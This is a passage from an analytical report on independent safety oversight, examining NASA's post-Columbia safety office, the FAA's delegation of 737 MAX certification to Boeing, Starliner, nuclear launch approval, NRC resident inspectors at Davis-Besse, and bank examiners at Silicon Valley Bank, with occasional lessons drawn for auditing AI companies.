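The votes did not change the ramps or the launch date. Griffin said he had not tried to sway anyone and that he needed to hear the views of the safety office and the chief engineer, "but all of that is advice". The measure Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer is the number of decisions that change after a challenge, which would not include this decision.

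It is hard to tell whether a veto would have kept Discovery on the ground. In a NASA statement two days after the review, O'Connor and Scolese said that the agency should redesign the ramps before flying, but that the crew could return safely. Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch* reported that they could have made a last private appeal to Griffin and chose not to. A no-go vote is easier to cast when it is advisory than when it would hold up the space station, so they might have voted differently if they had held a veto.

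Hale could not recall an earlier launch over the safety office's objections. Given the two accident inquiries, this is more likely to be because the office had seldom objected than because NASA had always heeded it. Dissent had become much easier since 2003. Hale remembered people leaving reviews before the Columbia accident and admitting in the corridor that they did not understand why it was safe to fly. In 2006, about 250 people filled the room and many asked questions. As the programme manager, Hale had an interest in saying that dissent had become easier, but the crossed-out certificate supports his account.

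The new organisation's contribution is less clear. O'Connor had resigned as head of the shuttle programme ten years earlier over a reorganisation that he thought would endanger crews, so he might have objected under any arrangement. And however frank the advice, the Administrator, who had to finish the space station by 2010, still made the decision.

### The panel outside NASA

NASA also had an external reviewer throughout, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire to examine the agency's safety studies, operating plans and management policies. Up to four of its nine members may be NASA employees, though few were in the years before Columbia. Its support staff are mostly full-time NASA employees. The panel can advise NASA but cannot stop a launch.

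The panel's record was mixed. In 1985 it told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as operational, because it was still experimental. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was ignoring the same advice 17 years after Challenger. But in November 1996, while NASA was moving much of the shuttle's safety work to a single contractor, the panel concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that cost-cutting was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk.

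The panel may have been right about NASA in 1996, because the harm came gradually afterwards, as experienced engineers changed jobs and NASA lost technical knowledge. An outside panel needs to be free to answer such a question and to revisit it later. In 1985, the panel also needed someone at NASA to act on its answer.

### What accident inquiries can prove

The Columbia inquiry's detail would be difficult to match by other means. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had 13 members and a staff of more than 120, who examined over 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. They could trace a single concern from an engineer's e-mail to the meeting where it was never raised. Some witnesses spoke off the record, which probably made them more candid, but outsiders cannot check what they said. About 400 NASA engineers assisted, so the board relied partly on the agency it was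 investigating.

But investigators work backwards from a disaster, and the board recognised the danger of hindsight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, had compared launching with known faults to Russian roulette. The board objected that the comparison works only in hindsight, since nobody at NASA had believed they were taking such a gamble. An inquiry also has no comparison group. Safety staff depended on the programme during the 87 successful missions between the accidents too. In those years NASA sometimes grounded the fleet, once over faulty wiring and once over cracked metal parts, because the danger was obvious. The dependence of safety staff may therefore matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was with the foam.

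Reviewers described the organisational fault before Columbia's final flight, which is the best reply to the charge of hindsight. The General Accounting Office described it in 1990, and a team chartered by NASA did so in 1999. NASA's inspector general criticised the overlapping safety jobs at Johnson Space Center in 2001, and the RAND-supported task force warned in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety body with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board then found the same fault that the Rogers Commission had found 17 years earlier, although the administrators, presidents and Congresses had changed.

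This makes coincidence a poor explanation, though the two inquiries were not wholly separate. The former astronaut Sally Ride served on both, and the board consulted Vaughan, who had written the best-known study of the first accident. The recurrence is better evidence that the fault existed than that an independent safety office would correct it. NASA had never fully carried out the Rogers Commission's recommendation, so the Columbia accident was not a test of whether a properly independent office would have worked. The flights that remained in 2006 were too few to test it either. With two losses in 113 launches, even an unreformed NASA would have had about a three-in-four chance of completing another 16 without a disaster.

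## Aircraft and spacecraft built by private companies

At NASA, the safety office and the shuttle programme answered to the same Administrator. A public body that reviews a private company's vehicle judges a design it does not own, and its main power is to withhold approval. The FAA reviews the design of every airliner built in the United States, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

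Much of the evidence about the approval comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The most telling evidence is in Boeing's e-mails and meeting minutes, although the staff chose which to quote.

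### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Under American law, the FAA can delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Under the present system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a whole company, and a unit of its employees does the checking. When Boeing was developing the MAX, these employees were called "authorised representatives". Boeing paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the agency's rules.

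Representatives can inspect and test a system and find that it complies. The FAA is supposed to review their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it approves the design. It intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and to stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

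The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for about 1,500 representatives. That is more than 60 representatives per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The international reviewers whom the FAA commissioned after the crashes doubted that this was enough staff.

Downer defended delegation on the grounds that FAA officials could judge the company representatives even when they could not judge the aircraft. To do that, officials need to know the representatives and have a say in who is chosen. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned in a report for 2012 that the new system had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving them. The FAA was also relying more on these company employees.

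### How the flight-control software passed

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

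Boeing expected pilots to correct such a malfunction. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the pilot's response time in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about it, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to.

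In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe the MCAS software. According to the minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function. They decided to present it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and an authorised representative agreed. The FAA's own engineers would have been more likely to review a new function.

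Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training requirements low. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In the incentive model, such a contract increases the builder's gain from an easy approval without changing the damage an accident would cause.

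In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

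One of those managers, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, told the investigators that he approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS after the redesign or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Its earlier assessment therefore applied to a weaker version of the software than the one that flew. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse when its conditions change. Under that rule, the earlier assessment would have lapsed after the redesign, provided that somebody had told the auditor about the change.

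Boeing had another chance to address the risks of MCAS after a test flight in June 2016, when the software counteracted the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. A representative raised concerns, including about faulty sensor readings, but his colleagues, mainly the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot kept fighting the software, which might leave the aircraft badly out of trim.

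On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The airline's maintenance and record-keeping also contributed to the crash. The aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. That crew landed safely but did not record what they had done, so the next crew did not know about it.

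### Who knew and who told the FAA

Boeing's representatives noticed the dangers. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and one raised concerns six months later about MCAS activating repeatedly. At least four knew about the ten-second test. Supporters of delegation expect insiders to notice such problems. But the committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA about the test, and the representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not report them to the FAA either. The committee also acknowledged that in some of these cases, not telling the FAA broke no rule.

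In another case, Boeing discovered in August 2017 that a cockpit warning did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. The warning was meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. The FAA later said that its safety rules did not require the warning, but that it had to work because it was part of the approved design.

Pressure from the company may explain some of this. In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had little reason to exaggerate these figures, which reached the committee through a whistleblower. But representatives who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, and the survey cannot show that pressure silenced those who knew about MCAS. Those representatives may instead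 have deferred to test pilots who seemed to know better, as Columbia's safety staff had deferred to the shuttle programme.

In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency did not delegate certification appropriately, as did 54% of those in the service that certifies aircraft. FAA managers had also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the Boeing 787. Taking every task back from Boeing would not have prevented these decisions, because FAA managers made them themselves.

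The committee's staff called this regulatory capture. The evidence supports what Moss and Carpenter call weak capture much better than strong capture. The staff investigated delegation only at Boeing, although four American manufacturers together approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. Without a comparison between them, it is hard to separate the effects of delegation from factors peculiar to Boeing.

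### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all this work itself. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the agency's certification engineers at 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. These figures are rough, and most of Boeing's engineers do not certify anything, but even a much larger FAA could not repeat their work. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

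American airlines also have an exceptional safety record. Between 2010 and 2018 they had one passenger death, while the country had more than 10 million commercial flights a year. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Manufacturers' employees had long been doing most of the regulatory work by then, so extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

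The record is weaker evidence on whether delegation makes flying safe, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contribute to it. It covers American carriers, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on the two MAX flights. Most flights also use designs whose faults earlier flights have already exposed. The record is therefore better evidence for delegating familiar work than for delegating a new flight-control function. The House committee thought success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

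In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to the agency's plan to rely less on its engineers during certification and more on audits afterwards. They argued that an audit months or years later was unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that passengers would already be flying on the aircraft by then. The unions had jobs to protect, but MCAS, which was already in the MAX's design, was the kind of unsafe feature they described.

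### What changed after the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which also ordered a panel of outside experts to study delegation. In February 2024, the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workforce. It also found that employees who checked aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, Associated Press, 2024). The panel was not wholly separate from the system it studied. Its final report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, acknowledges that the FAA's own delegation office helped with the analysis.

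Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its delegated staff. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the report (2024), the panel thought that this gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

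Approval of an aircraft's design is separate from the airworthiness certificate, which confirms that a particular finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Boeing kept its other delegated work, and in 2025 the FAA renewed the company's overall authorisation for three years. Reports that the FAA took away Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft, and has now given it back, can therefore mislead.

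In August 2023, FAA officials tried to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for its own planes again. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and had based their case for the 787 on only three inspections. The plan stalled in January 2024, when a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX.

The next attempt was more careful. Under a plan the FAA (2025) announced, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025. The FAA (2026) reported that the two had produced "comparable production quality findings" over eight months. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

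Because Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks, their checks can be compared directly, which is possible in few review systems. But the FAA's announcement gives no numbers, and Boeing's staff knew about the comparison at the time. Boeing and the FAA may also have missed the same defects, which only a test with planted defects would reveal. The comparison covered the quality of finished aircraft, not whether a Boeing representative who found a design flaw would now tell the FAA.

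The MAX-7, a version of the MAX that the FAA approved on 3 August 2026, is a better sign of change in design review. The FAA (2026) states that this time it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and cockpit alerts. Earlier reviews had missed the flaws in MCAS in the first three of these areas. The FAA also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerts and the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure.

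The process took almost a decade. Some of that time went to redesigning parts that needed it, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to closer review. The statement is also the agency's account of its own diligence, and nobody can yet judge the result from the aircraft's service record.

### Starliner and the commercial crew programme

NASA owned the shuttle and directed the contractors that worked on it. Under its Commercial Crew Program, it instead buys flights to the International Space Station from companies that develop and operate their own spacecraft. NASA is both customer and reviewer, because it still decides whether its astronauts may board.

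Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time on 5 June 2024. It temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached the International Space Station. The test should have lasted 8 to 14 days, but faults in the propulsion system kept the capsule in space for 93 days (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, 2026). NASA brought it back empty, and its two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after about nine months in space.

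An investigation team finished its report on Boeing's Starliner test flight in November 2025, and NASA published it on 19 February 2026. The team blamed hardware failures, gaps in qualification (the process of showing that equipment can do its job), leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. Together these created risks that did not meet NASA's standards for human spaceflight, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026). The report also criticised NASA's own leadership and culture, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

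NASA put the flight in its highest category of mishap, which also contains the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Nobody died on this flight, and NASA based the classification on the temporary loss of control and the financial cost. But a review before launch should find faults such as gaps in qualification, and NASA, a public body, let its own astronauts fly despite these gaps.

The usual explanations for a weak reviewer do not fit this case well. NASA did not depend on Boeing for funding, had decades of experience with crewed spacecraft, and could refuse to fly. When NASA published the report, its Administrator, Jared Isaacman, pointed out that Boeing had built Starliner but NASA had accepted it. He was new to the job, which probably made it easier for him to be frank about the decision to launch.

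As a customer, NASA also wanted Starliner to succeed. A reviewer who needs the product shares some of the builder's reasons to approve it. But once the capsule was at the station, NASA had another way to bring the crew home, which made it much easier to refuse to use Starliner for the return journey. A regulator or customer with only one supplier would find it harder to refuse.

### Conditions for reviewing a private builder

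The House committee criticised the FAA for asking Boeing too few questions about pilot training and the MAX's design. Better questions might have helped, but an official is unlikely to ask for a simulator result without knowing that the test took place. A right of access therefore needs to come with a duty on the company to report some things without being asked, such as a failed test of a critical function or a later change to that function. The committee drew this conclusion from the ten-second test. The duty has to be selective, because the documents from a company of Boeing's size could easily overwhelm 24 engineers.

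Employees who make these reports also need protection. In 2015, after the FAA found that some of Boeing's delegated staff had represented the company instead of the agency, Boeing agreed that the two people in charge of the delegated unit would not advocate for the company. That promise does little for an engineer who fears a poor salary ranking. Representatives would be better protected if someone outside the programme set their pay and if they could take concerns directly to the FAA. The agency's own engineers need similar protection. In its 2020 survey, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report safety issues.

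The regulator also has to understand the information it receives. Different FAA offices were responsible for different aspects of MCAS and did not keep one another informed. Only six of the 24 engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing were senior. If Downer is right that engineers learn to judge a system by working on it, the FAA should keep some difficult certification work even when a manufacturer could do it faster, because otherwise its staff will gradually lose the ability to check the rest. The inspector general saw a sign of this in 2015, when he reported that the FAA's oversight of delegated companies often found minor problems such as paperwork errors, which an official can find without understanding the aircraft.

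## Inspectors and review panels in nuclear safety and banking

FAA engineers depended on Boeing to tell them when MCAS changed. Regulators of nuclear plants and large banks depend less on companies to report changes, because they assign staff to one company for years at a time. For a spacecraft carrying nuclear material, a board from several government agencies reviews the safety analysis before the launch decision. At American nuclear weapons sites, a public board advises the Energy Department but cannot give it orders.

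| | Nuclear launch review board | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Examiners at large banks | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The agencies with seats on the board | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | The President, with the Senate's consent |
| Who pays? | NASA and the agency requesting the review agree the costs | The Commission, mostly from fees on plant owners | The regulator, partly from fees on banks | Congress |
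| What may they see? | The mission's safety analysis | Almost anything on the site | Almost any record or employee | Weapons sites and most of their records |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, unless an agency chooses to publish | Most inspection reports | Very little about a named bank | Recommendations, unless classified |
| Can they stop anything? | No | No, but the Commission can close the plant | No, but the regulator can restrict the bank | No |

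### Approving a nuclear launch

Most American spacecraft carrying nuclear material use a radioisotope power system, which turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. OKDiario's *From interplanetary spaceships to reactors on the Moon* cites NASA's count of 24 missions with such a system. A reactor can supply much more power, but the United States has launched only one, in 1965.

The main danger to the public is that a rocket explodes or a spacecraft falls back to Earth. In January 1978 the reactor-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down in northern Canada and scattered radioactivity over about 48,000 square miles. Searchers recovered an estimated 0.1% of the satellite's power source.

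A presidential directive had formalised the American approval process a few weeks earlier. As the process later worked, according to IDA, a research institute that advises the US government, NASA led an environmental study, the Energy Department led a safety analysis, and a panel from several agencies reviewed the analysis. President Trump revised the process in August 2019 with the memorandum *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (NSPM-20).

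Every federal mission with a nuclear system must still have a safety analysis report. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, has led this work for several missions. One of its managers, John Fulton, explained the method in Federal News Network's *Measuring the safety of nuclear space launches* (2024). For a simple early estimate, his team may assume that all the nuclear material escapes and calculate the dose people would receive. For a full report, the team models the spacecraft down to its screws. The launch company supplies data on how its rocket can fail and how often.

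NSPM-20 sorts launches into three tiers. Understanding them requires two terms, the A2 value and the rem. The A2 value comes from international transport rules and limits how much of a given radioactive substance may travel in certain packages. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and American radiation workers may normally receive up to 5 rem a year.

| Tier | Which launches it covers | Who decides on a federal launch |
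|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times the A2 value | The head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | More material than that; or a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes someone to 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor with uranium enriched to less than 20% | The head of the agency, after the interagency board's review |
| III | A chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 that an accident exposes someone to more than 25 rem; or a reactor with any other fuel | The President, or the director of the White House science office |

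The memorandum also sets safety guidelines for launches in every tier. The chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to between 25 millirem and 5 rem should be no more than 1 in 100. For exposures of 5 to 25 rem, it should be no more than 1 in 10,000, and for exposures above 25 rem, no more than 1 in 100,000. Officials should seek to meet these guidelines "as appropriate", which makes the guidelines weaker than legal limits.

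The tier thresholds are stricter than the guidelines, so a mission gets close scrutiny before it reaches the level of risk that the government wants to avoid. For example, a federal mission with a 1 in 500,000 chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem is well within the guideline but needs White House approval.

But the tier depends partly on the mission's own calculations. If its analysts put the chance of a 5-to-25-rem exposure at 1 in 900,000 instead of 1 in 1,100,000, a small radioactive source moves from Tier I, where the memorandum requires no board review, to Tier II, where it does. A mission team can influence how much review it gets, as Boeing's employees did when they described MCAS as part of an existing system. The thresholds for quantity and fuel are harder to manipulate, because a reviewer can check what is on board.

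### What the launch review board may do

The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board has members from NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission joins when appropriate. The board starts work once a mission has a basic concept, so that the mission team can fill gaps in its analysis without delaying the launch. It gives the sponsoring agency a written evaluation, which the agency's head must consider but need not follow.

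The board can recommend further analysis, but the memorandum does not assign it to do its own. According to Fulton, the old panel ran separate calculations to confirm his team's results, whereas the new board reviews the team's report and comments on it. Separate calculations can expose a false assumption that a reader of the report might accept. Losing them matters because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had attributed the weakness of NASA's safety office partly to its inability to do its own analysis. However, the new board is permanent and can carry lessons from one mission to the next, while the old panel was formed anew each time.

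The review panel's independence is weakest when NASA sponsors the mission. The head of the sponsoring agency has to request the review from NASA's Administrator and agree on its terms and cost, but for a NASA mission the Administrator fills both roles. The sponsor may also restrict which members take part to protect national security, after consulting the President's national security adviser. Most members come from agencies with no stake in the launch date, though the Energy Department has one when it supplies the power source.

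NASA is designing a reactor mission that will test this arrangement. Space Reactor-1 Freedom is due to leave for Mars in late 2028 and would be the first reactor-powered spacecraft to travel beyond Earth orbit. OKDiario reports that it will use low-enriched uranium, which would put it in Tier II unless the safety analysis finds too high a chance of a large exposure. In Tier II, NASA's Administrator would decide whether to launch. The current Administrator, Jared Isaacman, introduced the mission in March 2026. If the mission misses its planned launch window, it will have to wait about two years for the next.

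NASA promises interagency safety reviews and continuous oversight by a chief safety officer. It also plans to keep the reactor off until the spacecraft has left Earth orbit. This removes much of the danger, because a reactor that has never run contains very little of the highly radioactive waste that builds up during operation. But the design is still changing. After a review in October 2026, NASA reported that engineers had chosen a shorter boom, which brings the reactor closer to the rest of the spacecraft.

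NSPM-20 lets a mission reuse an earlier safety report on its power system if the mission stays within the conditions assumed in that report, called the "safety basis envelope". Anything outside the envelope needs further analysis, and the agency responsible for the report should review it every year. The same principle underlies Brundage and colleagues' proposal that AI audit findings should lapse when their conditions change.

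### Private launches and faster approvals

A private company that wants to launch nuclear material needs a licence from the Transportation Department, which handles licensing through the FAA. The Secretary of Transportation or a delegate decides whether to approve launches in all three tiers. A private launch can therefore go ahead with a transport official's approval even if it would need White House approval under NASA sponsorship. That official is not responsible for delivering the mission, but American law requires the department to promote commercial launches as well as license them.

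For a private launch in Tier II or III, the Secretary must consult other agencies that he considers appropriate, and may ask the interagency board for a review. The FAA's *Launch and Reentry of Space Nuclear Systems* (2023) explains how applicants can show that a launch is safe. The FAA judges each case separately, considering public health, property, national security and foreign policy. The guidance is not binding, and an applicant may propose another way to meet the regulations. Fulton pointed out in 2024 that the law did not automatically require a safety analysis report for a commercial launch, although the memorandum required one for a federal launch. The Secretary could decide whether to ask for one.

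The 2019 tiers appear to still be in force, and the FAA lists its 2023 guidance as active. But the government now wants faster approvals. In April 2026, a White House memorandum told agencies to look for efficiencies in safety analysis and launch approval, such as accepting one another's analyses, and asked for a roadmap within 90 days (White House, 2026). The deadlines behind this include a lunar reactor by 2030 and another in Earth orbit by 2031 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Accepting another agency's analysis avoids repeating good work but removes a chance to find mistakes.

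Commercial licensing is changing too. In March 2026 the FAA brought all launch and re-entry licensing under Part 450, which also covers nuclear payloads (FAA, 2026). In July it proposed waiving specified requirements of 13 environmental and natural resource laws for certain commercial licences and permits, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). A presidential policy issued in August set a goal for American sites to support more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. It created no new licensing regime, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues National Space Transportation Policy Targeting 1,000 Annual Launches*. If nuclear launches become more common, the board will have more reports to read, but no power to run its own calculations to check them.

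### Inspectors with an office at the plant

A nuclear power plant runs for decades and can become dangerous long after its approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, has therefore stationed inspectors at them since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. Plant owners pay most of the NRC's costs through compulsory fees. Unlike a client who hires an auditor, they cannot withhold the money or choose another regulator after a bad report.

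A resident inspector often starts the day in the control room, reading the operators' log and asking about anything unusual that happened overnight. Later, the inspector may watch a pump test, walk through the equipment rooms or read employees' reports of faults. Specialists from a regional office visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. Even together, these inspectors can examine only a sample of the plant's work.

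Federal regulations give resident inspectors at nuclear plants immediate access, equivalent to that of regular employees. The plant's owner must give them rent-free office space, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An evaluator embedded at an AI company would have to negotiate for each of these rights.

The NRC's resident inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The limit is meant to prevent the cultural capture that Moss and Carpenter's volume describes. But it also means the NRC regularly moves the people who know a plant best, and Downer's study of aviation suggests that such knowledge is hard to replace.

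Resident inspectors who find a problem report it to their regional office and ask the plant to correct it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades significant findings by colour, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. Plants with worse grades get more inspections. The NRC can also fine the owner or order the plant to shut down. It publishes most of its inspection reports, so journalists and people living nearby can see what inspectors found and ask whether the owner has fixed it.

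The NRC is under pressure to streamline its inspections. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required it to look for more efficient ways to inspect, including wider use of information technology. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its oversight process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks", and gave it 18 months to complete the new rules. Neither measure abolished resident inspectors. Cutting routine checks could give them more time for serious dangers, but only if the NRC can judge in advance which dangers are serious, as it failed to do at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

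### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a large hole in the lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. That left only a stainless-steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back the high-pressure water when the reactor was running. Engineers had designed the lining to resist corrosion, not to hold that pressure. If it had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling systems.

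The corrosion had continued for several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. They could not see the hole from where they usually worked because the lid is inside the containment building, partly covered by insulation, and people can examine it properly only when the reactor is shut down. But there were signs elsewhere in the building, where rust and boric acid kept clogging air filters and cooling equipment, which workers had to clean or replace unusually often. NRC staff knew about some of these problems but did not connect them with the lid.

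The General Accounting Office reported in 2004 that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so inspectors had looked less closely and asked fewer questions. Some staff also did not understand how badly boric acid could damage the steel. Being on site every day may have made the problem harder to notice, because each clogged filter looked much like the last. NASA had similarly become used to foam damage on the shuttle.

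The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also misled the NRC. In a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, it acknowledged that employees had knowingly made false statements to the regulator, and it paid $28 million. An inspector with a right to see every record can still be deceived by false ones, and may have to examine the equipment to discover that they are false.

In 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, which led indirectly to the discovery at Davis-Besse. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had driven much of the decision.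 The NRC's chairman disputed this and defended the decision on safety grounds.

The NRC had the power to stop the reactor and had drafted an order to do so, yet the plant ran for almost seven more weeks. The staff suspected cracked nozzles but did not know about the hole. An early shutdown had a definite cost, while its benefit depended on a fault nobody had yet confirmed. NASA reviewers faced much the same difficulty with Columbia. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the reactor did not restart until 2004.

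### Examiners assigned to one bank

A bank can become unsafe within weeks without any visible sign in its offices, so supervisors follow its accounts and decisions continuously. Several American agencies share this work. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks and also some banks directly. In 2014 it had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking companies. Such teams read regular reports, including some daily ones, meet managers and directors, and examine selected subjects in depth.

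The law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs, but they mostly judge how well its managers identify and control risk, rather than checking every loan. This resembles the second-order regulation that Downer found in aviation. Examiners also look at individual loans and accounts, especially if they doubt what managers have told them. They have wide discretion over what to investigate, and some writers want governments to supervise AI companies in a similar way.

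At the end of an examination, examiners rate the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. They also issue warnings called "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" for more urgent problems. If the bank does not respond adequately, the regulator can issue a binding order, impose a fine, remove executives or restrict the bank's business. In 2018, after a series of scandals, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing, and it kept the restriction until 2025.

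These powers are strong, but the law seldom specifies when supervisors must use them. Examiners have to persuade their superiors that a bank's weaknesses justify a confrontation, often while the bank is still profitable. Managers can easily agree that a warning is plausible and still delay acting on it.

Ratings and most warnings are confidential, and the bank cannot publish them. If a regulator announced that a bank might run short of cash, depositors could rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Confidentiality may also make managers more candid. But it prevents depositors and investors from pressing a bank to correct a fault that supervisors have found, and the public cannot see when supervisors are slow to act.

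### Silicon Valley Bank's unresolved warnings

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, and its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as these companies deposited money from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

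The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review showed that examiners had found many of the bank's problems. In 2021 they issued six findings about its plans for obtaining cash in a crisis, and in 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

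Examiners moved more slowly on interest rate risk. They noted weaknesses in how the bank handled it in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. The bank failed before they had lowered the relevant rating, as they planned to, or completed an agreement that would have committed it to improvements.

Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. As the bank grew, it moved to a different supervisory team, which caused delay. Barr also blamed looser rules and a change in policy. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions.

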